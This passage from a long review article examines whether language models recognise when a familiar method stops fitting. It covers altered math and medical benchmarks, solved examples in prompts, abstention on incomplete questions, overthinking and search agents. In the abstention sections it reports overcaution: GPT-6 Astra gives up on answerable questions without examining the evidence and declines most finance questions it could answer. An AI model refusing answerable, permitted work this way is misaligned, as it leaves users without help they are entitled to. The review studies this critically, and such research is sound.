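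Avena and colleagues also found that average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 reached 84% on the second set when it reasoned first. Much of that gap has causes other than models missing a change to a familiar problem, because most of the 20 problems are not altered classics with a reversed answer. Some are classics with a new story and the same underlying structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on these. The models had failed to see that the familiar method still worked, which is the opposite of the Einstellung effect.

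A model can notice that a puzzle has changed and still misread it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a study of modified puzzles and competition problems, describes models that dismiss the changed condition as a mistake in the question and wrongly conclude that the user meant the familiar problem. A person who knows the original might also suspect a typo.

Competition mathematics allows larger tests. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn existing problems into small programs that produce new versions and calculate their answers. The new versions change the numbers, names or wording but keep the underlying calculation. Experts checked and accepted all 220 of the harder items. The researchers then compared 16 models on the originals and the new versions.

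The problems came from four sources, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises. Another source, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), is a difficult school competition whose problems circulate widely online. A third, Beyond-AIME, is at least as difficult but much less widely used.

| Average accuracy of 16 models | Original problems | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
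| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME sets. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94.0% to 81.3% on AIME 2024, and MiniMax M2 fell from 84.7% to 55.7%. The stable results on Beyond-AIME suggest that the rewriting itself did not make hard problems harder. The drop was also twice as large for the AIME set that had been in circulation longer, though the researchers had edited both sets to a similar degree. Cheng and colleagues conclude that familiarity had inflated the original scores.

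However, familiarity can inflate a score without any Einstellung effect. A model that partly remembers the answer to an original problem loses that help on a new version, so its accuracy falls even if it never misapplies a method. The original method also still works in most of the new versions, so they do not test whether a model can tell when a method has stopped working.

Two failures that Cheng and colleagues examined in detail are closer to the effect. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a five-by-five grid, but then treated a one-by-two grid as if it were two by two. The new grid is far smaller, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the failure. The model seems to have assumed that the grid was still square, which is an error in representing the problem.

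The other failure is harder to interpret. The original problem asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every vertex of one colour lands where the other colour was. This is possible only if the first colour covers at most half of the vertices, so the solution counts the cases with up to four vertices of that colour. A 12-sided version needs the cases up to six. Gemini 3 Pro handled the cases up to four correctly and went wrong at five. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the old solution, but the model may just have miscounted, since there are 792 ways to choose five vertices out of 12, compared with 70 ways to choose four out of eight.

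*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests the choice of method more directly. It contains two versions of each of 279 hard problems, both altered by hand. One has a small change that preserves the method of solution, and the other has a larger change that invalidates it. The accuracy of the reasoning model o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points on problems with the larger change. The new method may also be harder, so the cause of an error is clear only when the model's working shows that it used the old method.

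### Diagnoses that one detail should overturn

Two diseases can produce nearly the same symptoms and differ in one or two decisive details. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair describes a patient with one disease. In the second, a language model has replaced the details that distinguish that disease from a similar one with details that point to the similar disease. The rest of the description stays the same, but the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met their standards.

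The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeated its diagnosis on the altered version. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly and had a trap rate of 51.9%.

A model that does not repeat the old diagnosis may still be wrong, because it can name a third disease. Chen and colleagues report how often each model got both cases right, which makes it possible to calculate all three outcomes:

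| Response to the altered case, where the original was right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Gave the right new diagnosis | Named another disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models can be more susceptible because they have learned the usual patterns so well that contrary evidence affects them less. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate on the original cases, and both had trap rates above 50%.

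The full results give this claim little support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower trap rate than GPT-5 but reached the right new diagnosis no more often, because it more often named a third disease. Lingshu-7B, a small model that diagnosed only 14.9% of the original cases correctly, had one of the lowest trap rates for the same reason. A model can therefore have a low trap rate because its wrong answers vary, even if it hasn't noticed the change. Baichuan-M2-32B, a mid-sized medical model with lower baseline accuracy than GPT-5, had the highest trap rate. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model had a rate of 54.2% and the 235-billion-parameter model 43.3%. Chen and colleagues themselves find no meaningful correlation between size and robustness.

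The test shows that several models favour the old diagnosis. In the altered cases, GPT-5 named the original disease 1.8 times as often as its rival. In more than 35% of its errors, its reasoning ignored the decisive detail. In the rest, it acknowledged the detail but often analysed it too little or explained it away.

The test cannot easily separate a fixed habit from a gap in medical knowledge, because a model that doesn't know which symptom distinguishes two diseases will also give both cases the same diagnosis. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the source data rated the two diseases almost equally likely, so even the original cases were difficult.

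Some evidence suggests that the models knew enough to make the new diagnosis. Three of them, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether each altered case pointed to the new disease, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed that it did. On average, these three therefore accepted the new diagnosis in at least two-thirds of the pairs when someone proposed it, but they reached it much less often on their own. Agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding one, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

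### Examples in the prompt

Luchins's participants learned the recipe from the puzzles they had just solved. A language model can pick up a strategy in the same way from in-context examples, which are solved cases that a user puts in the prompt to show what they want.

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 tasks from five sciences to test how solved examples in the prompt affect models. In one task, the model receives temperature readings from a cooling object and has to predict when the object will reach 30°C. One strategy is to recall Newton's law of cooling, work out the room temperature and cooling rate from the readings, and calculate the answer. Another is to estimate the answer from the trend in the numbers from solved examples.

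GPT-5.2 attempted each task 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten examples. Each example gave only the inputs and the right answer. The researchers generated the examples with the same scientific law that the task required. GPT-4o used the written reasoning to sort the attempts into those that derived the answer from a known law, those that fitted a pattern to the numbers, and those that mixed the two. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 96 of 100 cases.

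| | Knowledge-based attempts, without → with examples | Accuracy, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 100.0% → 80.3% | 88.3% → 72.7% |
| Chemistry | 91.8% → 81.3% | 66.0% → 59.8% |
| Physics | 99.8% → 93.8% | 85.0% → 85.2% |
| Biology | 87.8% → 74.7% | 71.2% → 72.5% |
| Geoscience | 85.7% → 65.7% | 55.3% → 68.7% |

The share of knowledge-based attempts fell in every field, by 6 to 20 percentage points, but accuracy fell clearly in only two fields and rose in one. Jang and colleagues attribute this difference to the quality of the strategy that the examples displaced. In economics, the known formulas worked well: GPT-5.2 used them in every attempt without examples and was right 88.3% of the time. When examples were provided, the mixed attempts were right only 50.9% of the time.

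In one economics task, the model had to calculate consumer surplus, the benefit buyers gain by paying less than they were willing to. Without examples, the model derived the correct value of 1,481.5. With examples, it correctly calculated that the market would sell 66.7 units, but then took the examples with the nearest quantities, 60 and 70, and interpolated between their surpluses to get 1,544.8. Surplus also depends on how steeply the price falls as sales rise, which differed between examples, so the quantity alone could not give the right answer.

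The model's own approach was weaker in geoscience, where knowledge-based attempts without examples were right only 54.1% of the time. One task asks how long a particle takes to settle after the depth of the water changes. The model used the right law but subtracted the change in depth when it should have added it. In the examples, the settling time increased, and the model got the right answer by following them.

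This case looks more like a misread question than a poor choice of method. When examples were present, accuracy among knowledge-based geoscience attempts rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. The examples made clear what the question meant, which may have helped even when the model kept its formula. Alternatively, the model may have abandoned its formula mainly on the tasks where it had been failing. Either way, the improvement did not come only from replacing a weak strategy with a better one.

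How often GPT-5.2 switched strategies is better evidence of whether it could judge strategy fit than its accuracy is. A model that judged fit well would keep its formulas in economics and question them in geoscience, but GPT-5.2 abandoned them about equally often in both. It could have tested its formula by applying it to one of the ten examples and comparing the result with the answer supplied. That check would have confirmed the surplus formula and exposed the error about depth.

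Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, showed the same pattern in accuracy. With examples, they lost 6 to 10 points in economics and gained 10 to 18 in geoscience. Jang and colleagues did not report how often these models changed strategy.

Adding worked solutions to the examples helped only when the solutions fitted the task. When each example showed a full solution to a different problem from the same field, GPT-5.2's economics accuracy was 77.5%, still well below the 88.3% it reached without examples. Its accuracy was at least 98.6% in every field when the examples solved the same type of problem. Copying a procedure is a good strategy when the procedure fits, and the difficulty is recognising when it doesn't, but Jang and colleagues dismiss the second result as copying.

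### Habits formed in a conversation

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to the water jars. The benchmark tests how a model's memory of earlier exchanges can harm its next answer, and one of its four categories has 350 items designed to produce the Einstellung effect. The instructions for constructing these items call for a conversation in which the user poses a long series of problems that all require the same laborious strategy, and the assistant solves each one correctly. The last problem resembles the others but has a much shorter solution. The model also answers this problem without the preceding conversation, so each item has the kind of comparison group that Luchins used.

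With the full conversation, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 44.4 out of 100 on these items, down from 71.0, and Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, scored 50.9, down from 63.2. The last problem was the same in both conditions, so the drops cannot be due to a harder problem.

These scores average correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, so they are not error rates. A model that reaches the right answer by the long route also loses marks, as in Luchins's puzzle with a target of 20 units, where the old recipe worked but took more steps than needed. Wang and colleagues do not break down the scores for this category, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from wrong answers.

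Two of their examples use a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In one, the earlier problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the last one gives the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1. The solution uses a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number: 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24. Gemini found this solution when it saw the problem alone, but not when the problem came after the earlier ones. But the game usually allows only the four basic operations, and a long series of problems that use nothing else could reasonably suggest that this rule applies. Wang and colleagues reply that the model did use a factorial when it saw the problem alone. This shows that the model could find the solution, but not that it was wrong to infer a rule from the conversation.

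The other example is a clearer failure. Given 0, 2, 2 and 8, a model that had not seen the conversation found 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24, which works because 0! equals 1. After the conversation, it used only basic arithmetic and answered 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 = 24, although the left side equals 32. Even if it treated factorials as against the rules, it should have noticed that its calculation was wrong.

The length of a conversation might also lower scores on its own. To test this in two other categories, Wang and colleagues removed only the misleading element from the conversation. Scores then rose to just below or slightly above their level without any conversation. They report no such control for the Einstellung items, where it would mean replacing the repeated strategy with varied ones.

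How the harness stores the conversation also affected scores. Gemini scored 44.4 on the Einstellung items with the full text of the conversation and 65.5 with LightMem, a memory system that compresses earlier exchanges. The LightMem score was much closer to Gemini's score without any conversation. Qwen3-30B improved less, from 50.9 to 56.6.

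## Do models notice when step-by-step analysis is the wrong approach?

Reasoning step by step often corrects the errors that rules of thumb produce. For example, several models that told users to walk to the car wash answered "drive" when they reasoned first. But analysis can be the wrong strategy. The problem may not contain enough information to determine an answer, or the data may not meet a method's assumptions. Some problems have no agreed method, and on others a quick judgement works better than a careful one.

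### Questions that lack a necessary fact

A vet prescribes 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a language model how much to give the dog. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a question that cannot have a definite answer. The dose is 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram dog, and calculation cannot reveal how much the owner's dog weighs. A good answer explains that the dose depends on the dog's weight and asks for it, rather than assuming a weight and stating a dose.

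Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to give a definite answer and instead asks for more information, points out a problem or says it doesn't know. A model that abstains for the right reason has noticed that calculating won't work and has switched to another approach.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested this by removing facts from mathematics problems. They define a missing premise exactly. Let *F*(*P*, *Q*) be the set of answers to question *Q* that follow logically from the facts *P*. The original question has one answer, and after the removal of a fact, which leaves *P*′, it no longer does:

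|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P*′, *Q*)| ≠ 1

In one of the original problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. Without the length of a sprint, the total is 9 × *d*, where *d* could be any distance.

Fan and colleagues made 582 incomplete questions from the grade-school exercises in GSM8K. They gave both the incomplete and complete versions to 12 models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o judged whether each response identified the missing fact and then either asked for it or declined to answer.

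| | Abstained, fact missing | Abstained, question complete | Average length, fact missing (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 16.0% | 0.2% | 5,024 |

Each incomplete question is paired with a complete one, so subtracting the second column from the first gives a measure like the selectivity score for the car wash pairs. It is 0.55 for o1, 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for DeepSeek R1. These models almost never objected to complete questions, so nearly all their errors were failures to object to incomplete ones.

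Most of the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones, but models from different companies differ in many ways besides reasoning. Comparing s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct avoids much of this problem, because s1.1-32B is the Qwen model with extra training in long reasoning. Its abstention rate was 16.0%, compared with 44.0% for the original. However, o1 had the highest rate in the table, so training a model to reason does not inevitably make it abstain less.

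The failing models had usually detected the problem. Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into steps and had GPT-4o check whether any step expressed doubt that the question could be solved. DeepSeek R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete questions, on average at about the second step, and s1.1-32B did so in all of them. Yet each model abstained in only about one case in six, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is a failure of control rather than monitoring.

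The wording suggests that these doubts are more than a verbal habit. s1.1-32B used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" an average of 85 times when a question was incomplete, compared with eight times when it was complete. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

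The grading may overstate the failure in some cases. A response counts as abstaining only if it declines to answer or asks for the missing fact, so one that includes a note that the distance is missing, assumes 60 metres and gives the total doesn't count. That response could still be helpful for a school exercise with an obvious omission, but a similar assumption about the dog's medicine could be dangerous.

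How often models abstain also depends on the type of gap. Fan and colleagues paired 300 stories with unrelated questions, such as a story about cookies with a question about pencils. DeepSeek R1 abstained in 84.3% of these cases and GPT-4o in 96.3%. On 58 incomplete competition problems, their rates fell to 3.8% and 15.4%. Finding the gap in a competition problem takes some mathematics, so a model may fail there because it could not represent the problem, not because it ignored a warning.

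In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues cover a wider range of situations, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or gives a caveat, which is more lenient than Fan and colleagues' rule. A small language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

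The 20 models tested on the benchmark did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but struggled with most other kinds. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and often invented the missing fact.

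Models abstained more often when a prompt described the situations in which they should not answer, and they did not become much more likely to reject answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the prompt improves models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty. It still worked better than similar prompts did on the everyday decisions in CORE-100, where they hardly improved selectivity.

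### Newer models and the opposite error

Models released in 2026 are much better at recognising insufficient evidence in at least one demanding setting. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that use four decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in the landscape. Twelve of its questions cannot be answered from the evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs. Judging whether they were responding to the evidence also requires checking how often they abstained on questions that do have an answer, such as the benchmark's questions about recognising features of the land.

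| | Abstained, evidence insufficient | Abstained, recognition question with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol distinguished well between questions that had an answer and questions that did not. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all the cases where it should have, but also in more than a third of the cases where it should have answered. On these answerable questions, it typically gave up after only two tool calls (requests to the software that supplied images and data), and in 95% of the runs where it gave up, it had not looked at a single image, so it could hardly have judged the images inadequate. Twelve questions are too few to rank the best models, and the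 two kinds of question differ in other ways besides whether they have an answer.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) provides a tighter comparison, with less favourable results. It uses two versions of multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, one of which replaces the correct option with another wrong one. A model that recognised the change would abstain far more often on the altered version. Across eight recent models, the abstention rate rose by an average of only 5 percentage points. Astra had the largest increase, 11 points, but it already abstained on 63% of questions when the correct answer was available. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically significant change after correction for the number of tests.

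The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how they responded to the missing answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always picked an option, whereas the Claude models abstained on between 36% and 49% of the questions that had a correct option. An abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of judgement. The test also depends on knowledge, since a model that does not know the right answer cannot tell that it is missing. The question about James's sprints, by contrast, contains all the information needed to spot the gap.

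A model that can tell its information is out of date must instead choose whether to answer at all. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions from January to September 2026, many of them probably too recent to be covered in the models' training. When "I don't know" was an option, GPT-6 Astra chose it 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the questions it did answer. When it had to pick one of the four other options, it was right 53.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random guessing, so it had declined many questions it could have answered correctly.

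Whether that was a mistake depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering everything earns an average of 0.538 − 0.462*c* points per question. With the option to abstain, Astra answered 3.6% of the time and was nearly always right, so it earned about 0.035 points per question whatever the penalty. Abstaining is therefore better when *c* exceeds about 1.1. The cautious policy is sensible for an investor who could lose heavily on bad information, but it gives up about half the available points in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

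### When thinking longer makes the answer worse

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps. Sometimes it only wastes time. Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 "What is the value of a?" and told it nothing else about *a*. It reasoned for several minutes, using thousands of tokens, then answered 2. Overthinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one.

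Deliberation can make people perform worse too. Someone who has just described a face in words is often worse at picking it out from a set of similar faces, probably because words capture little of what makes a face distinctive. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought would also make models perform worse on six tasks where deliberation harms people's performance. It clearly did on three.

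The three tasks were judging strings of letters, learning categories and recognising faces. In the first, the model sees strings generated by a hidden set of rules and must say whether new strings follow the same rules. People tend to learn such patterns better when they don't try to put the rules into words. GPT-4o, answering directly, was 36 percentage points more accurate than the reasoning model o1-preview. They are different models, but GPT-4o also did worse when told to reason first. In the category task, models had several passes through a list to learn which items belonged to which category, and the most obvious rule had exceptions. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o needed more than four times as many passes to learn every label as it did without one.

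The effects on the other three tasks were mixed. Some reasons deliberation harms people, such as a small working memory, do not apply to a model that can reread everything it has written. Tasks on which people overthink are therefore a useful place to look for the same weakness in models, but they do not reliably predict where it will appear.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which reasoning models become less accurate the longer they reason. One question gives someone an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but the longer the Claude models of the time reasoned, the more the irrelevant details distracted them. OpenAI's models were less distracted. They were more likely to fail when a simple question resembled a famous puzzle, because they tried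 to apply the puzzle's solution, much as practised participants did with Luchins's water jars.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to plausible but weaker ones such as sleep and stress. In a long chain of thought, a model can find a reason to use almost any fact in the question. Solved examples largely corrected the error by showing which facts mattered.

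Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning does harm, so their results do not show how often it does. Kirichenko and colleagues found a milder version of this harm in questions not designed to produce it. They cut off s1.1-32B's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made the model more accurate on answerable questions. It did not make the model abstain more on incomplete GSM8K problems, and it made the model abstain less on another set of unanswerable word problems. They got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

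The pattern has persisted in some later models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models abstain when they should, using 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. Six models abstained between 9.2% and 39.0% of the time. In the GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning effort lowered the rate, while model size made little difference. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object mentioned was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to more than one object. The low rate for ambiguous instructions is easier to excuse, since a robot told to "bring me the cup" may reasonably bring either of two cups.

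In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whether and how long the model would reason. Such experiments show that the amount of reasoning affects the result, but they do not test whether a model can choose the right amount. The informal car wash test in May 2026 came closer, because two of the products it covered set their own amount of reasoning. One of them, Grok 4.3, answered wrongly after very little reasoning. A model that chose well would think longer about the car wash and less about the fruit. Some developers leave the decision to a separate controller that cuts reasoning short.

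### When a formal method's assumptions fail

In a hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug, five patients take the drug and five take a placebo. A nurse measures each patient 20 times, which gives 100 readings in each group. The average reading is 5 units lower in the drug group.

A common way to judge such a difference is the *t*-test, which divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. Suppose the readings in each group have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10.2 units. An analyst who treats the 100 readings as separate pieces of evidence gets

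standard error = 10.2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.4

*t* = 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.5

If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand trials, so the drug appears to work.

But this version of the test assumes that the readings are independent, and 20 readings from one person are not. Someone with high blood pressure will have 20 high readings. The trial really has five independent results per group, one for each patient. If the patients' averages have a standard deviation of 10 units, the calculation becomes

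standard error = 10 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 6.3

*t* = 5 / 6.3 ≈ 0.8

A difference of this size would now arise by chance in about 45% of trials, so the data provide almost no evidence that the drug works.

The list of 200 readings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the mistake depends on how the nurse collected them. An experimenter could therefore test a model with two versions of the spreadsheet that contain identical numbers. One would describe them as 20 readings from each of five patients per group, and the other as one reading from each of 100 patients per group. Only the second version would justify the first calculation, so a model that always warned about independence would fail on it.

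In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024), Zhu, Du and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether models could identify which statistical methods were applicable to a question, given a description of the data. GPT-4o's best result was about 65%. The models mostly erred by picking methods whose conditions the data did not meet, while people more often mistook the kind of task. This matches the weakness that Johnson and colleagues describe, but GPT-4o is several generations old, and choosing a method from a description is different from analysing a dataset as an agent. An agent can plot the data or check an assumption, but it also has more opportunities to miss these steps.

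### Problems with no agreed method

Many everyday problems have no right analysis, unlike the blood pressure trial, which has one even if it is easy to miss. For example, a close friend might take a day or two to answer your messages, although they are attentive in person and active on social media, and you have started to feel hurt. Before you can solve the problem, you have to decide what it is. It might be a difference in habits, a cooling friendship or your own expectations.

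Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 30 problems, including this one, in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. Ten are well-structured story problems, ten (including the one about the friend) ask for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten are ill-structured case analyses. Participants recruited online thought aloud as they worked, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models each worked through every problem once, producing 450 written chains of thought, or traces.

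The full study is much larger, with 192,000 traces from 18 models. Most come from 16 text models that each attempted 10,597 problems, only 539 of which are ill-structured. Another 18,000 are traces about images from an existing training dataset. People or templates produced some of these, and other AI models refined them, so they don't show how one model reasons by itself.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues looked for 28 "cognitive elements" in each trace. Some are ways of working on a problem, such as selective attention (picking out the relevant details) and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards an answer). Others are forms of metacognition, such as assessing one's own knowledge, choosing a strategy and evaluating progress. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). It followed written guidelines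 with examples, which the researchers had refined on a pilot set of human transcripts. The researchers then examined how often each element appeared, in what order, and whether it was associated with a correct answer.

Models showed nearly every element that people did, but typically in a different order from the one associated with success. They most often began with forward chaining (36% of traces on problems solved by a fixed procedure and 45% on diagnosis problems), which meant building a solution before representing the problem. The sequence most strongly associated with success on both types began with selective attention. On the simpler story problems, however, the successful sequences of both people and models began with forward chaining, since calculating at once is reasonable when the problem is already clear.

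These figures show an association, and the order may not have caused the difference. When a problem's important details are easy to find, a model is more likely to begin by listing them, and the problem may also be easier to solve. The typical sequence is also a composite that the researchers built by repeatedly taking the most common next element, so perhaps few individual traces follow it from beginning to end.

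Logical coherence differed more between right and wrong answers in people's reasoning than in models'. On the scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, it averaged 1.81 in people's correct transcripts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones. For models the gap was only 0.18. People who go wrong often become confused, but a model can write orderly paragraphs that lead to a wrong answer. Coherent reasoning from a model is therefore weak evidence that its answer can be trusted.

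How much models checked their work was a better sign of whether they were right. In incorrect traces, they devoted 71% less of their reasoning to verifying individual steps and 44% less to evaluating overall progress than in correct ones. People, by contrast, spent more of their reasoning on metacognition when they went wrong (25%, compared with 17% in correct transcripts), mainly because they talked about their own limits. Some said they were not good at this type of problem. They had noticed they were struggling, but that did not lead them to the right answer.

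As problems became less structured, people talked more about their goals and about what they did and did not know, and kept checking their work at a similar rate. Models did less of all three. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work through training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recompute. If so, models monitor their reasoning least on loosely structured problems, where Johnson and colleagues think monitoring matters most.

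But the average scores for correct, incorrect and all traces imply that only about 38% of the human answers were marked correct, compared with about 79% of the models' answers. Part of this gap may come from the grading. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for problems without a verifiable solution. A person's rambling spoken answer might have lost marks for looking unlike the reference. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that more human-like metacognition alone would have made these models more accurate.

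Coding the text of a trace can show what a model wrote, how often and in what order, and can reveal differences that a score for the final answer would hide, such as a missing check. It cannot show that a passage contributed to the answer. "Let me verify this" may introduce a real check or a repetition of the same claim, and a chain of thought may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Comparisons with people are harder still, because people leave practised steps unsaid when they think aloud. An incoherent transcript might also come from a participant who was making little effort, which would explain the wrong answer equally well.

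Li, Kargupta and colleagues tried an intervention, which provides stronger evidence than a correlation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the sequence associated with success on each type of problem into instructions, which they placed before the question. The instructions for a dilemma were to identify the competing positions, then think of possible resolutions, and then work out where each would lead. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Each model had originally solved half of its problems and failed the other half, so the test could detect harm as well as improvement.

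| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest models | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Five middle models | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five weakest models | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The strongest models improved most on ill-structured problems, and dilemmas account for nearly two-thirds of that gain. These models improved by 8.4 points on case analyses, but their 2.0-point gain on design problems is within the margin of error. The weakest models lost accuracy overall, and one with 1.5 billion parameters lost 13.1 points. Li, Kargupta and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, and that small models cannot do both. The strongest models tested were open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, well below the best systems of 2026.

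The gain on dilemmas suggests that these models could reason more suitably than they did by default. But dilemmas have no verifiable answer, so the grader compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. The instructions may therefore have made the responses more like the reference answers without making them wiser. Comparing guided answers with unguided ones also doesn't show whether the particular sequence mattered. Testing instructions of the same length with an unsuitable sequence would help to settle that.

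Even if the improvement is real, the guided models did not have to work out which approach a problem called for. Another model, o4-mini, had already classified each problem, and the researchers gave the guided models the structure for that type to follow.

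## Do models change course when their approach is failing?

As a solver works on a problem, it keeps getting evidence about whether its strategy fits, so it has to keep deciding whether to continue. It can stay too long with a failing approach or abandon a good one too soon.

A rational solver compares the expected value of continuing with that of the best alternative. It ignores the effort already spent, which is gone whichever option it takes. Suppose a programmer has spent ten hours trying to repair a fault, and a working program is worth 100 units. One more repair attempt takes effort worth 10 units and has a 20% chance of success. Rewriting the faulty part takes effort worth 25 units and has a 50% chance.

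Continue: 0.20 × 100 − 10 = 10

Switch: 0.50 × 100 − 25 = 25

The programmer should rewrite the code whether the repairs have taken ten minutes or ten hours. People who continue because they have already invested so much commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

Past work can still matter indirectly. Failed attempts are evidence that the next one will fail too, and partial progress can leave less work to do. If success were worth 100 points and the repair were nearly done, with a 90% chance of success for 5 points of effort, continuing would be worth 85 points. An experimenter therefore learns little from how often a model switches without also knowing which approach was better.

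### Search agents with a history of dead ends

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a record of fruitless searches makes an agent keep pursuing a wrong lead. They generated 200 fictional worlds, each described in at most a few dozen short documents, and gave agents one tool to search the documents and another to open them.

For one question, an agent had to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The right trail runs through four documents, from the event to a visiting delegation, then to the delegation's leader, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. The leader, Dagny Hollman, was the curator and founded Cobalt. Another trail starts with the event's organising committee and doesn't lead to the answer. Xiao and Yu put ten searches along this second trail into the agent's context, as though the agent had already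 made them, and told it to continue. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. It counted as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

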